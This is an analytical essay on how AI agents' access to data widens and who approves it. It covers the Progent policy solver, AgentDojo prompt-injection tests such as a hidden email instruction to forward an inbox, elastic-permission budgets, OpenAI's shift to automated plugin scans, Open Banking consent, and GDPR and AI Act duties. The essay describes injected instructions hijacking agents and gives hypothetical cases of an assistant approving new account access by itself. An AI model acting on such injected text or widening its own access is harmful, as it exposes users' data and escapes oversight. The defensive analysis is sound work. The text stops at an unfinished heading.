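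The agent then learns the user's Slack name, and the model proposes limiting messages to that name. The solver proves that this only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically. Next, the agent reads an email with a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If the instruction leads the model to propose access to the email-sending tool, the solver reports another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

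Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink, whatever the model proposes. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. But the solver can't distinguish an expansion prompted by Alice's to-do list from one prompted by the attacker's instruction, so the approver has to tell them apart.

Progent also limits how often attackers can try to influence a policy update. The model first decides from the tool call alone whether the result could justify a change. The result of writing a file, for instance, usually couldn't justify one. The model reads the possibly malicious result only if it decides that the result could.

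### What Progent's tests measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The benchmark hides malicious instructions in the data that tools return, then measures how often the attacks succeed and how often the agent finishes the user's task. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, powered the agent and wrote the policies.

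| Setting | Successful attacks on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent, again with every expansion approved automatically. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. On both benchmarks, agents completed about as many of their users' tasks as before.

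The headline result of 1.0 percent does not measure the value of approval, because nobody refused anything. The first policy alone accounts for 37.4 of the 38.9 percentage points by which attacks fell, which is good evidence for starting each task with narrow permissions. The evidence for reviewing expansions is weaker, because the 0 percent result assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients or accept an attacker's address.

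Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so the solver spares reviewers most of the work. A large company could still have many expansions to approve. If its agents carried out 10,000 tasks a day with five updates each, 6 percent would be 3,000 approvals a day.

Shi and colleagues also tried attacks designed for Progent, such as text telling the model to update the policy and allow more tools. These raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade an agent to choose a different legitimate hotel, which Progent isn't designed to stop, and corrected the results of another attack by hand because the benchmark counted blocked calls as successes. Both decisions seem reasonable, but they make the figures harder to compare with other AgentDojo results. Progent also lowered the success rate by fewer percentage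 points for models that already resisted attacks better, such as Claude Sonnet 4, where it fell from 6.8 to 0.5 percent.

### Whether Progent has a fixed outer limit

An expansion in Progent lasts for one task, so approving it doesn't permanently widen an integration. A company writes lasting rules as "generic policies", which stay fixed while the agent works. A task's policy cannot allow a call that a generic policy forbids.

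The generic policy limits the task's policy only through explicit prohibitions. Shi and colleagues state that the combined policies never allow more than the generic policy does, but in their procedure, if the generic policy neither allows nor forbids a call, the task's policy can still allow it. For example, if the manufacturer's generic policy doesn't mention bank balances, the model can propose access to them and an approver can grant it in the middle of a task.

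The manufacturer could close this gap by forbidding every call to the supplier's finance system except reading invoices. Each rule applies to one tool, so the manufacturer would have to write a similar rule whenever it adds a tool. The generic policies in the AgentDojo tests forbade nothing and allowed tools that only read non-sensitive data. A company copying that setup would have to decide carefully which data is non-sensitive, because reading a bank balance can do harm even though it changes nothing.

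### The case for elastic permissions

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (October 2026), Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa argue that an agent's authority should grow and shrink with its task, usually without a person approving each step. They worry that broad permissions leave unneeded access for attackers to exploit, while narrow ones produce so many approval requests that users accept them to get on with their work. They also want agents to have information about how much authority each option would use. They cite a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool over 30 percent of the time.

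In their design, an agent normally holds a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow others for a limited time from an "envelope" that its owner has set. Each borrowed permission costs units from a budget that refills gradually, and the agent sees the prices before it chooses. The cost per minute is

*s* × Σ (*h* × *w*)

where the sum runs over the borrowed permissions. The power *w* of a permission is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination.

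The main forbidden combination is text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. An agent with all three could read a malicious instruction, collect secrets and send them to the attacker. The multiplier is 1.5 if the agent has one of the three and 3 if it has two, and the system refuses any request that would add the third. Under these rules, the rate for an agent that reads public comments and borrows permission to read and write public code is 3 × (1 + 3), or 12 units a minute.

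Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the design with a coding agent whose owner has 48 private repositories. In a legitimate task, the agent borrows read access first, adds write access only after finding the problem, and returns both early. This costs 93 units, compared with 240 for borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start. In an attack, a hidden instruction makes the agent request access to one private repository after another. It gets eight before the price exceeds its budget. The system also blocks its attempt to publish what it has read, because publishing would complete the forbidden combination.

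These figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen to make the design's behaviour visible, and Parkinson and colleagues say the figures are not experimental results. Nobody has yet shown that agents would respond to the prices. In the simulation, the fixed rule against the combination stopped the theft by keeping the private code from leaving. The budget only limited how many repositories the agent could read and for how long.

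### Elastic permissions inside a fixed limit

The proposal is compatible with a fixed outer limit, because the envelope is one. The agent can't gain authority outside it "without a change of policy". If *B* is the baseline, *V* the envelope and *H* the authority the agent holds at a given moment, then *B* ⊆ *H* ⊆ *V*. *H* grows and shrinks during the task, while *V* stays as the owner set it. A company can therefore apply the solver's test to the envelope and require a recorded approval whenever a new version allows more than the previous one.

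The disagreement with Progent is about who decides on growth inside the limit.

| Change during a task | Progent | Elastic least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a permission | Automatic | Automatic when the loan ends, or earlier if the agent returns it |
| Add a permission inside the limit | Needs approval, unless the company has set that tool to automatic | Automatic while the budget lasts |
| Go beyond the limit | Blocked until someone changes the generic policy | Blocked until the owner changes the envelope |

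The size of the envelope is very important because an agent's scope can grow automatically within it. In the example, the coding agent's envelope included reading and writing all 50 repositories, so its blast radius had to be calculated from all 50, however small its baseline. An owner who set a large envelope to avoid future paperwork would have approved most widenings in advance without considering any of them.

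Access to bank balances is a poor candidate for automatic growth because, as Parkinson and colleagues point out, a disclosure can happen in seconds, before a budget runs out. They recommend prohibiting access whose misuse nobody can undo, or requiring approval for every use. Their main forbidden combination would also block the engineer's request as it stands. The purchasing agent already has two of the three parts, since it reads invoices written by an outside company and sends orders back, and a bank balance would be the third. The manufacturer could have a separate program read the balance and tell the purchasing agent only whether the supplier has enough cash for the order. This would give the purchasing team what it needs without revealing the figure to an agent that a malicious invoice could hijack.

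The baseline can also grow. If an agent borrows the same permission in enough of its recent tasks, the system suggests making it permanent, and the owner decides. Parkinson and colleagues warn that individually reasonable additions can accumulate into excessive access. A solver can help here if the company compares each new policy with the launch policy as well as the version just before it. After ten approved changes, the comparison with the launch policy shows everything the agent can now do that nobody had in mind when they approved the launch use case, not just what the tenth change added.

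### What a proof leaves for people to decide

A solver's proof covers only the facts in its model. A comparison of policy texts misses, for example, changes to data labels, a tool that starts returning more data, or an agent that gains access by asking another agent. A company can cover some of these changes by giving the solver the current labels, group memberships and links between agents along with the rules, and by repeating the comparison whenever any of them changes. Relabelling a balance as "trade" data would then show up as a widening. The comparison would still miss a change inside the supplier's own software unless the supplier reported it.

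A policy can also pass every comparison and still allow too much if the first version was too broad, as Drift's access to Cloudflare's data seems to have been. A change that provably narrows a policy can also cause harm. In AWS's photo-sharing example, a developer tidies up a policy and accidentally stops people from viewing their own private photos. The toolkit correctly reports the new policy as "less permissive", so a check that blocked only broader policies would let it through.

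The business may need a change even if the solver proves that it widens the policy. The solver shows the approvers what they would be accepting. In the running example, it lists two new requests, and the approvers see that the accounts agent has no reason to make one of them. The engineer adds the purchasing agent's name to the rule and runs the comparison again. Only one new request remains, and the supplier and the manufacturer can decide whether to allow it.

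## OpenAI's plugin directory: from resubmission to daily automated scans

A company can compare two versions of a policy only if it can read both. When an agent uses a tool on another company's server, it usually gets a description of the tool but not its code. OpenAI has this problem with the plugins that outside developers offer to its users. It used to require a new review whenever a developer changed the description of a published tool. Between the end of August and early November 2026, it switched to automated checks, and a plugin can now gain a tool without anyone at OpenAI approving it.

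### How a plugin's tools reach ChatGPT

A plugin can contain written instructions called skills, a connection to an MCP server that the developer runs, or both. When ChatGPT connects, the server sends a list of its tools, giving each tool's name, a plain-language description, the inputs it accepts and often the format of its results. The model uses this list to choose a tool for the user's request. ChatGPT then sends the inputs to the server, which runs its own code and returns a result.

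If a tool needs the user's account, ChatGPT asks the user to sign in and consent to the requested permissions, then attaches an OAuth token to each call. According to OpenAI's *Apps SDK* developer documentation, as of April 2026, the server must check the token and its scopes on every call. The developer labels each tool, for example as read-only or destructive. These labels affect how ChatGPT presents a call to the user, but they don't restrict what the server does.

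Suppose the supplier in the running example keeps its invoices and bank balances with an accounting software company. That company publishes a ChatGPT plugin with one tool, "find document", which the supplier's staff use to look up orders and invoices. Later, the company wants the plugin to return bank balances too. It could add a second tool, add an option to the existing one, or change the code on its server without changing the description. OpenAI can't stop the company from changing its own server, but it does control which tools and descriptions ChatGPT uses.

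### The earlier rule: a locked description

OpenAI began accepting app submissions on 17 December 2025, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT to third party apps after review process*. It later distributed these apps as plugins. In *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission* on OpenAI's forum, a developer quoted an early rule that "tool names, signatures, and descriptions are locked for safety" after publication. A tool's signature is the set of inputs and outputs it declares. By 23 April 2026, OpenAI had broadened the wording: "Once your app is published, all submitted information is locked for safety." To change anything, a developer had to create a new version, explain the change in release notes and submit that version for another review.

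OpenAI enforced the lock by storing a copy of the tool list at submission. ChatGPT kept using that copy until OpenAI had approved a new version and the developer had published it. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez reported changing a tool's description and reinstalling the plugin, but ChatGPT still showed the old description. Mark G. replied that this was expected. As of 31 August 2026, OpenAI's *Plugins* documentation still required a review for any change to a tool's name, description, inputs, outputs or labels.

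The lock sometimes failed. In another forum thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a developer noticed ChatGPT loading new interface files before OpenAI had approved the version they belonged to. Someone replying for OpenAI confirmed that a bug had released the files early.

OpenAI had been less strict with its first ChatGPT plugins, launched in 2023. Each had a manifest (a short file introducing the plugin) and a specification of the requests it could handle. According to OpenAI's instructions, which a developer quoted in *Process for updating plugins*, ChatGPT fetched the latest specification with every request, so changes reached users immediately. Developers had to resubmit a plugin only if they changed its manifest. They could therefore add a new kind of request without a review, which the 2025 rule no longer allowed.

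### What a reviewer receives

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* lists what a developer must prepare for the first review of a plugin with an MCP server. The table shows whether each item would reveal that a later version of the accounting plugin had moved from documents to bank balances.

| Item | What it contains | Would it reveal the bank balances? |
|---|---|---|
| Test account | Sign-in details and sample data | Only if the sample data includes balances and the reviewer asks for them |
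| Five cases that should work | A prompt, the expected tools and the expected result | Only if the developer adds a case about balances |
| Three cases that the plugin should decline | A request and the expected refusal or other safe response | Yes, if one of them asks for a balance and the reviewer tries it |
| Video | A demonstration of the test cases and functions | Only if the developer records the new function |
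| Release notes | A summary of what changed | Yes, if the developer mentions the balances |

Four of the five depend on the developer choosing to show the change. With the test account, a reviewer could find it alone, but only if the developer had put balances in the sample data. OpenAI also scans the server for its list of tools, which is better evidence because a new tool called "get bank balance" would appear there even if the developer left it out of the release notes. But the list would not reveal the change if "find document" had started returning balances under its old description.

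The cases that a plugin should decline could be the most useful item, because they can test whether the plugin stays within its launch use case. OpenAI's sample submission, for a note-search plugin, includes requests to transfer $100, delete every note and open somebody else's workspace. The accounting company could include "Show me our bank balance". If a later version answered that request, it would fail the test, giving the reviewer a reason to ask why. But the developer picks the cases and can replace them. If a later upload contains no cases, OpenAI keeps the old ones, so an update that adds balances could arrive with eight cases all about documents.

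A reviewer who did see the balances might have no grounds to object if the tool was accurately described. OpenAI rejects plugins that return user-related data not disclosed in their privacy policies, but a company's bank balance may not count as personal data. OpenAI's guidelines also prohibit plugins from executing money transfers and from collecting card data, health information, government identity numbers or passwords. Neither rule covers reading a bank balance. The supplier still needs to decide whether a plugin it adopted for invoices should also have access to its bank balances, because OpenAI's reviewers decide only whether a tool is acceptable in a public directory.

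### Waiting for approval

Developers complained about how long reviews took. One wrote in the thread on server URLs that an update had been waiting for two weeks, and later confirmed that OpenAI had approved it after about that long. According to a reply on OpenAI's behalf, submissions had increased greatly and extra reviewing capacity would take another two to three weeks to arrive. In *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, another developer reported waiting almost two months for approval of a small interface fix that did not change the tools. These are individual accounts, and people who get quick approvals have little reason to post about them. OpenAI gave no estimates of review times, so it's hard to know what was typical.

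Some developers also weren't sure which changes needed a review. In *Questions About MCP Server Changes and ChatGPT App Re-submission*, one asked about speeding up a system behind the server without changing the server itself. A reply signed Mark G. told them to submit a new version even for this change. Under OpenAI's August documentation, by contrast, developers could fix their servers without a review as long as the published tool descriptions were still accurate.

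OpenAI reviewed only one version of a plugin at a time. A developer could release at most 26 versions a year if every review took two weeks, or six if each took two months. Developers also had to keep the old tools working during the review, because ChatGPT kept using the old list. A security fix that changed a tool's inputs would have waited in the same queue as a new feature.

Long waits may also have made descriptions less accurate. A developer who changed a tool could avoid waiting for a review by leaving its description alone. None of these threads shows anyone exploiting this, but a busy developer would have been tempted to keep an old description that was still roughly right.

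### Daily scans

By 5 November 2026, OpenAI was telling developers that it scanned every published plugin's server daily and that eligible changes would go live once they passed automated checks. Developers no longer had to submit or publish a new version for these changes, and they could request an immediate scan after updating a server.

OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, as it stood on 23 November, gives the example of a developer who simultaneously adds a tool for creating notes to a notes plugin, lets its search tool look in a particular folder, and deletes its tool for archiving notes. The next scan removes the archiving tool immediately. The other two changes go through separate checks, so if the new tool passes and the search change doesn't, users get the new tool and keep the old search description. If a check can't finish, OpenAI holds the update even if the check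 has found no problem.

A developer whose change is on hold can correct it and request another scan, or appeal to OpenAI's review team. The team considers all the held tool changes from that scan together, and automatic updates stop until the appeal is over. After the initial review, people at OpenAI therefore mainly see tool changes that failed a check and led to an appeal. They would not normally see a balance tool that passed the checks.

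Removing a tool from a published plugin has become much easier. Under the earlier rule, ChatGPT kept offering a deleted tool until OpenAI approved a version without it, so deleting one could break the plugin. Now the tool disappears at the next scan, which is appropriately quick for a change that narrows a plugin's scope.

But OpenAI's new process is just as quick for changes that widen a plugin's scope. A new tool for showing bank balances goes through the same automated route as a spelling correction. The two guides list what the scans compare with the published version (descriptions, inputs, outputs and labels), but not which differences would put a change on hold. Changes to a plugin's logo, listing text or skills still require a new version and a review. The accounting company might therefore be able to start showing bank balances without anyone's approval, although it would need OpenAI's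 approval to change its logo.

It isn't clear exactly when or why OpenAI made the switch. As of 25 November, OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* had no entry about it, and the latest entry was from August. The changelog mostly covers plugins' interfaces, so OpenAI may have announced the change elsewhere. The growing number of submissions is a plausible reason. OpenAI had already reduced some repeated reviews, according to the forum post *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*. Once it had approved an app to embed external web pages, it stopped sending later versions through a more sensitive review just because they embedded such pages.

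### When the description stays the same

Under both rules, OpenAI checked a tool's description while ChatGPT sent every call to the developer's live server. The table compares the accounting company's three ways of adding bank balances.

| Change | Earlier rule | Rule in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a "get bank balance" tool | Available after a review and publication of a new version | Available after automated checks |
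| Add a "balances" option to "find document" | Available after a review and publication of a new version | Available after automated checks |
| Return balances from "find document" with the same description and inputs | Immediate, with no review | Immediate, with no review |

OpenAI tells developers that it keeps a copy of each tool's definition but not of the server's code, and that server changes take effect before a scan can discover or approve them. This delay does little harm with a new tool, because ChatGPT doesn't offer the tool until it has passed the scan. But if a change affects only a tool's results, a scan that compares definitions won't detect it, however often it runs.

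The third change could easily happen by accident. Suppose "find document" accepts any search phrase and searches a store of the supplier's files. An engineer at the accounting company adds bank statements to that store for an unrelated project. The next time someone at the supplier asks ChatGPT for everything about a customer, the tool returns a statement showing the balance. The engineer did not edit the plugin and may not know it exists.

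A strict output format would prevent some of these accidents. If the developer declares that the tool returns an invoice number, a date and an amount, a result with an extra "balance" field doesn't fit the declaration. But OpenAI doesn't require developers to declare a format, and a result can include free text as well. OpenAI's guidelines require results to be relevant to the request and to the tool's stated purpose, and OpenAI can remove a plugin that breaks them. That gives developers a reason to be careful, but the removal comes only after the data has reached the user's conversation.

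ChatGPT's permission prompts are also unlikely to catch this. OpenAI says that since June 2026 users have been able to choose whether connected apps always ask for permission, ask before making changes, or ask only before important changes. Reading a balance changes nothing, so only the first setting would reliably produce a prompt. Even then, the user would probably see a request to use "find document", which they had approved many times before.

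OpenAI could narrow the gap by rerunning each plugin's original test cases during the daily scan and looking for new kinds of data in the results. It already asks developers to keep the test account working for later reviews, though neither guide mentions using the account in scans. Rerunning the tests would catch the engineer's mistake if the test account contained bank statements too. It would be weaker against a dishonest developer, who could set up the server to send the test account only invoices. The supplier can run a similar test itself by regularly asking the plugin for a balance from its own account and checking that it gets none.

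### Who decides that a plugin may do more

Under the earlier rule, someone at the developer's company with permission to submit plugins had to create a version, describe the change and confirm that it followed OpenAI's policies. OpenAI then approved or rejected it by email, and someone had to select "Publish". If a customer later asked who had allowed the plugin to read balances, both companies would have had a record of the decision, although OpenAI's approval may have relied on automated scans as well as manual review.

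Now an engineer who can update the server can add a tool without having permission to submit plugins, and nobody has to select "Publish". Apart from an automated check, this is close to changing a configuration flag. OpenAI still verifies the publisher's identity and its control of the server's domain, so the supplier knows which company to hold responsible. But there may be no record that anyone at that company decided to widen the plugin's scope. The company can restore that record by keeping its tool definitions in a code repository and requiring a second person to approve changes. Neither guide mentions telling existing users when a plugin gains a tool, so the supplier would also want its contract to require notice.

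Automated checks are clearly better for corrections and removals, because users get fixes within about a day and every plugin gets the same checks without waiting for a reviewer. The case for them is weaker when a plugin gains access to new data, because nobody has asked whether its users want that. OpenAI's scans already compare each tool with the published version, so they could send a change to a person if it adds a tool, an input or an OAuth scope, or removes a tool's read-only label, and let other changes through. Some harmless additions would then wait for a review, and OpenAI has published no figures on how many. It is also uncertain how well reviewers would handle them.

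In workspaces that companies manage themselves, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" copy of an approved app's tools until the company's administrators refresh it and publish the changes, according to a reply to Shay-NoodleSeed in *MCP App updates / notification*. This gives the decision to people who know why the company adopted the app. An administrator at the supplier would see a new balance tool and could refuse it, even if it met all of OpenAI's rules. But ChatGPT did not tell administrators when an app needed a review, and users could get errors if the developer's server had changed in the meantime. Shay-NoodleSeed complained that users thought the app was broken.

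Google's OAuth verification also requires a review for added access, but it covers permissions instead of tool descriptions. If an outside developer with approval for calendar access later wants to read users' Gmail, the developer has to apply again for that OAuth scope, and users have to consent to the new permission. Google can enforce this because it holds the data and won't release email to a token that covers only calendars, even if the developer has rewritten the app.

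OpenAI can't do the same for the accounting plugin, because the balances are on the accounting company's servers. Even under Google's method, an app with permission to read a whole mailbox to find travel bookings can start reading the bank statements there without requesting another scope. Splitting access into narrower scopes would help only if the company holding the data can tell a travel booking from a bank statement.

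## When the law requires a new permission: UK Open Banking and European Union law

UK banks, like Google with Gmail, hold the data that an outside service wants, so they can refuse to release it. Open Banking is the system through which people and businesses let authorised services read their UK bank accounts. A budgeting app might use it to collect a customer's spending records from three banks. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 require the customer's explicit consent and forbid a service from using the data for anything except the account service the customer asked for.

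### The permissions in a consent

Open Banking Limited, which maintains the technical standard, turns consent into a list of permissions that a bank's software can check. Its *Account and Transaction API Profile* defines about twenty permissions, and a service that holds one can read every data item it covers. Its *Permissions & Data Clusters for AIS journeys* (2026) explains what each permission reveals.

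| Permission | What the service can read |
|---|---|
| Accounts Basic | The account's currency and nickname |
| Accounts Detail | The above, plus the account name, number and sort code |
| Balances | The amount, whether it is in credit or debit, and any credit line |
| Transactions Basic | Amounts, dates and references, but not who paid or was paid |
| Transactions Detail | The above, plus the payer or payee |

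These permissions overlap. The technical specification also puts an optional running balance under Transactions Detail, and Statements Detail includes balance amounts. A service can therefore learn a balance without the Balances permission, and a reviewer who looks only for that permission would miss this access.

The service first agrees the terms with the customer. Open Banking Limited's *Consent* (2026) recommends stating why the service needs the data, what the customer gets in return, which data it will read and for how long. The service then registers the permissions with the bank, along with any end date and any limit on how far back it may read transactions. The bank checks the customer's identity, shows the request and asks which accounts the request should cover. The customer can only accept or reject the permissions as a whole, and the bank can't edit them.

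This gives the decision to the account holder, but doesn't necessarily require two people to approve it, even when a company requires two signatories for its bank account. The standard leaves each bank to design its own consent process for such accounts.

### A request for balances

Suppose the supplier in the running example uses a cash-flow service that holds only the Accounts Basic permission, which it needs to list the supplier's accounts by nickname. The service's provider now wants it to show balances too.

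1. An engineer at the service switches on a "show balances" feature, and the software asks the bank for a balance.
2. The bank looks up the consent, finds no permission for balances and refuses.
3. The service asks the supplier to agree to a new consent that lists both Accounts Basic and Balances.
4. The service registers the new consent, and the bank asks someone at the supplier to log in and authorise it.
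5. That person approves the request and selects the accounts. The bank issues a token for the new consent, and the service can read the balances.

Under Open Banking Limited's March 2026 guidelines, the supplier needs a new consent to add data such as balances, and the customer must log in at the bank again, because the standard has no way to edit part of a consent. Australia's rules let customers amend an existing consent, but according to Consumer Data Standards' *Amending consents*, they must still authenticate with the company that holds the data if the amendment changes which data a service collects.

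The engineer's flag has no effect at step 2 because another organisation enforces the limit. The limit is also more precise than the token's OAuth scope, which is "accounts" before and after the change, so only the consent shows whether the service may read balances.

Narrowing access is much easier, because the supplier can cancel a consent through the service or directly at the bank without anyone else's approval. A customer can have several consents with the same service, so if the supplier kept the old consent and cancels the new one, the service can go back to listing accounts by nickname.

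Access can still grow under an existing consent in two ways. Banks may let customers choose to add accounts to it, and the standard can add data to an existing permission without the customer making that choice. According to Open Banking Limited's *Version control* (2026), version 4.0.1, published on 1 April, added details of intermediary banks to the transaction records covered by the Transactions Detail permission. The change list mentions no new consent for customers who had already granted that permission. These details are hardly sensitive, but the permission now covers more data under the same name, much as relabelling a field did in Lee and Lee's experiment.

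The same change list shows no change to how customers give or widen consent, though the law behind the process may change. In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, the UK government committed to replacing the legal rules on customer authentication with rules set by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator. It also promised to put a long-term framework for Open Banking before Parliament by the end of the year. The fresh login at the bank could therefore take a different form.

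### What agents change

*Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (April 2026), a brief from the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), examines how agents disturb arrangements like these. FDX sets standards for sharing financial data in North America. The brief raises questions for the industry but doesn't propose rules, and its examples are hypothetical.

Consent screens are designed for a person to read. In one of FDX's examples, a customer asks an AI assistant to connect a bank account to an app and keep it connected. A year later, the assistant renews the access by itself. Six months after that, the app requests access to the customer's investment accounts, and the assistant approves the request because it seems to fit the customer's goals. In the UK, the bank would require a new login before releasing the extra data. That would stop an assistant that couldn't log in, but a successful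 login shows only that someone or something had the customer's credentials and device, not that the customer read the request.

Permissions are also easiest to choose for an app with a fixed purpose. The developer of a budgeting app knows in advance that it needs transaction data. An assistant might help with a budget today and then be asked whether the customer pays too much for insurance, which it can't answer without payment records from accounts it can't read. The developer can request access to everything at the start, which increases the potential damage if something goes wrong, or interrupt the customer for permission whenever a new question needs new data.

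FDX warns that if the official route is too rigid, agents may log in with customers' passwords instead. This is a serious objection to strict permissions, because a password typically lets the agent see everything the customer can, and the bank may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. A consent process for agents has to be quick enough that developers prefer it to asking for a password.

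An agent can also use the same permission very differently from the software it replaces. FDX describes a company that replaces a nightly script with an agent using the same credentials. The caller looks identical to the bank, but the agent chooses which accounts to query and how often, and might download the full transaction history every five minutes. Checking permissions would not stop this, because each request is within the scope the customer approved. The bank would have to limit the volume of requests or look for unusual patterns.

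The agent may then share the data more widely than the customer expects. It might send transactions to an outside company's language model for analysis, even though that company has no agreement with the bank. FDX prefers a design that sends the model only a narrow question, such as what kind of shop a merchant code refers to, without the customer's records. Cancelling consent stops new data from reaching the agent, but months of spending patterns may remain in its memory, where they are harder to find and delete than records in an ordinary database.

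### A document agent that starts rating people

The consent registered with a UK bank also has no field for the purpose. The service shows the customer a purpose, but the bank receives only the permissions and dates. If a service collects balances to forecast cash flow and later uses them to rate borrowers, the bank receives the same requests as before. The company that uses the data is therefore responsible for the purpose, and European Union law places duties on that company.

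Suppose the manufacturer operates in the EU and sells spare parts on credit to self-employed repairers. To open an account, each repairer sends proof of address and a bank statement. An agent bought from a software vendor files these documents and copies names, addresses and account numbers into a database. Then an employee in the credit department adds one line to the agent's instructions, asking it to rate from 1 to 10 how likely each repairer is to pay. Sales staff start refusing credit to anyone who scores below 4.

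The agent reads the same documents with the same token and makes no request that the old policy refused. A solver comparing the access policies before and after the change would therefore find no widening. However, the change could determine whether the repairers can afford parts.

### Purpose and risk under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers data about identifiable living people. Article 5(1)(b) requires a company to collect such data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and prohibits further use that is incompatible with them. Unless the person consents to a new purpose or a law provides for it, Article 6(4) requires the company to judge whether that purpose is compatible with the original one, taking at least five factors into account.

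| Factor in Article 6(4) | The repairers' bank statements |
|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Weak: opening an account is not the same as rating someone's finances |
| Context in which the company collected the data | The repairers supplied statements to confirm their account details |
| Nature of the data | Revealing, since a statement can show income, debts and medical payments |
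| Possible consequences | The manufacturer may refuse credit |
| Safeguards | None so far, though the manufacturer could remove unneeded transactions |

The rating is probably incompatible with the original purpose. The manufacturer would then need the repairers' consent or a law that permits the new use, and would have to tell the repairers about the new purpose before starting. If the manufacturer had told them on the application form that it would use statements to assess credit, this would not be a new purpose. The manufacturer would still need a legal basis for the assessment, but it could have settled that before launch.

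The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for people. Under Article 35(11), the company must, where necessary, review whether its processing still matches that assessment, at least when the risk changes. The employee's instruction changes the risk a great deal without changing the data. If the manufacturer never assessed the filing agent because filing seemed harmless, it probably has to carry out a first assessment. It must also ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one. That brings in a second person, but the officer's role is only advisory.

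Neither duty helps much with the bank balances in the running example, because the supplier is a company and a company's balance is not normally personal data. The GDPR would apply if the supplier were a sole trader, or if the agent read a statement that named employees or individual customers. Otherwise, protection for the balance depends mainly on the contract between the two companies and, if the data comes through Open Banking, on the supplier's consent at the bank.

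### Who becomes the provider under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for high-risk systems on the provider, usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. A company that uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, unless the system is used to detect financial fraud.

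Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer or anyone else who changes the intended purpose of a system already on the market in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The rule covers general-purpose systems, so it could apply to a company that sets up an ordinary chatbot to score loan applicants.

In the repairers' case, the manufacturer would take over the provider's duties, and the vendor would no longer count as the provider of that system. The manufacturer would have to manage the system's risks, document how it works, make sure it keeps logs, design it so that people can oversee it, assess whether it meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database. The manufacturer would have trouble doing this alone because it didn't build the agent.

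The vendor must normally provide information and technical access. But it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. A manufacturer that ignored such a clause could take on all the provider's duties without much of the information it needs to meet them. It would often do better to buy a product intended for credit assessment, whose vendor already has those duties. If the document agent's vendor began advertising it for rating borrowers, the vendor would be responsible as the provider.

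The Act exempts certain systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, such as putting documents in order for a person to assess. Copying the closing balance from a bank statement into a form for a credit officer might qualify. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and rating someone's ability to pay from a bank statement is almost certainly profiling. Article 25 doesn't specify whether one employee's unauthorised instruction is enough to modify a system's intended purpose, but the manufacturer would struggle to argue that it isn't once sales staff rely on the scores.

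If the supplier is a limited company, rating it would not make the agent high-risk on this ground, because the Act's rule applies only to creditworthiness checks on natural persons.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in The National Law Review that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. If the employee changed the instructions today, the manufacturer would not yet have a provider's duties under Article 25, though the GDPR already applies. The Act also generally does not apply to high-risk systems already in use when the duties start, unless their design later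 changes significantly.

### What the rules leave to engineering

| Rule | What triggers it | What it demands | What the company has to build or decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Open Banking standard | A service wants data outside its consent | A new consent and a fresh login at the bank | Control over how it uses data it already holds |
| GDPR, Articles 5 and 6 | A new purpose for personal data | A compatible purpose, consent or a law | A way to notice and block the new use |
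| GDPR, Article 35(11) | A change in risk | A review against the impact assessment | A link between software changes and the people who do reviews |
| AI Act, Article 25 | A new purpose that makes a system high-risk | A provider's duties for whoever changed the purpose | A limit on who can change the agent's purpose |

Only the first of these rules comes with a technical barrier outside the company that wants more access, and that barrier depends on each bank following the standard. According to Open Banking Limited's *Read-Write API Specifications*, banks choose which version to implement, and some customer safeguards that the guidelines present as compulsory, such as a screen listing all current consents, are not legally required of services.

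Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act would stop the credit department's new instruction from running, so the employee could break both laws in a minute without knowing it. The manufacturer might find out only when a repairer complained. It would still be answerable under both laws, and the GDPR requires it to be able to demonstrate that it complies. A regulator would ask what the manufacturer had assessed and when. The manufacturer could answer with an approval record that names the new purpose and includes the compatibility assessment, though neither law requires two people to sign one.

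The manufacturer could store the agent's instructions with its policies, so that changing them needs approval too. It could also include a purpose in each rule, as Lee and Lee's agreement did by allowing access only for customs clearance. But an agent can state the permitted purpose in its request and then use the data for something else. Limiting what the agent can produce is more reliable. If the database accepts only a name, an address and an account number from the document agent, the agent can't record a credit score there. An employee could still ask for scores in a chat window, so the manufacturer would have to apply the same limit in the chat too. A separate agent for credit assessment, with its own credentials and approval, would make any later change of purpose easier to see.

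### When people stop reading the requests

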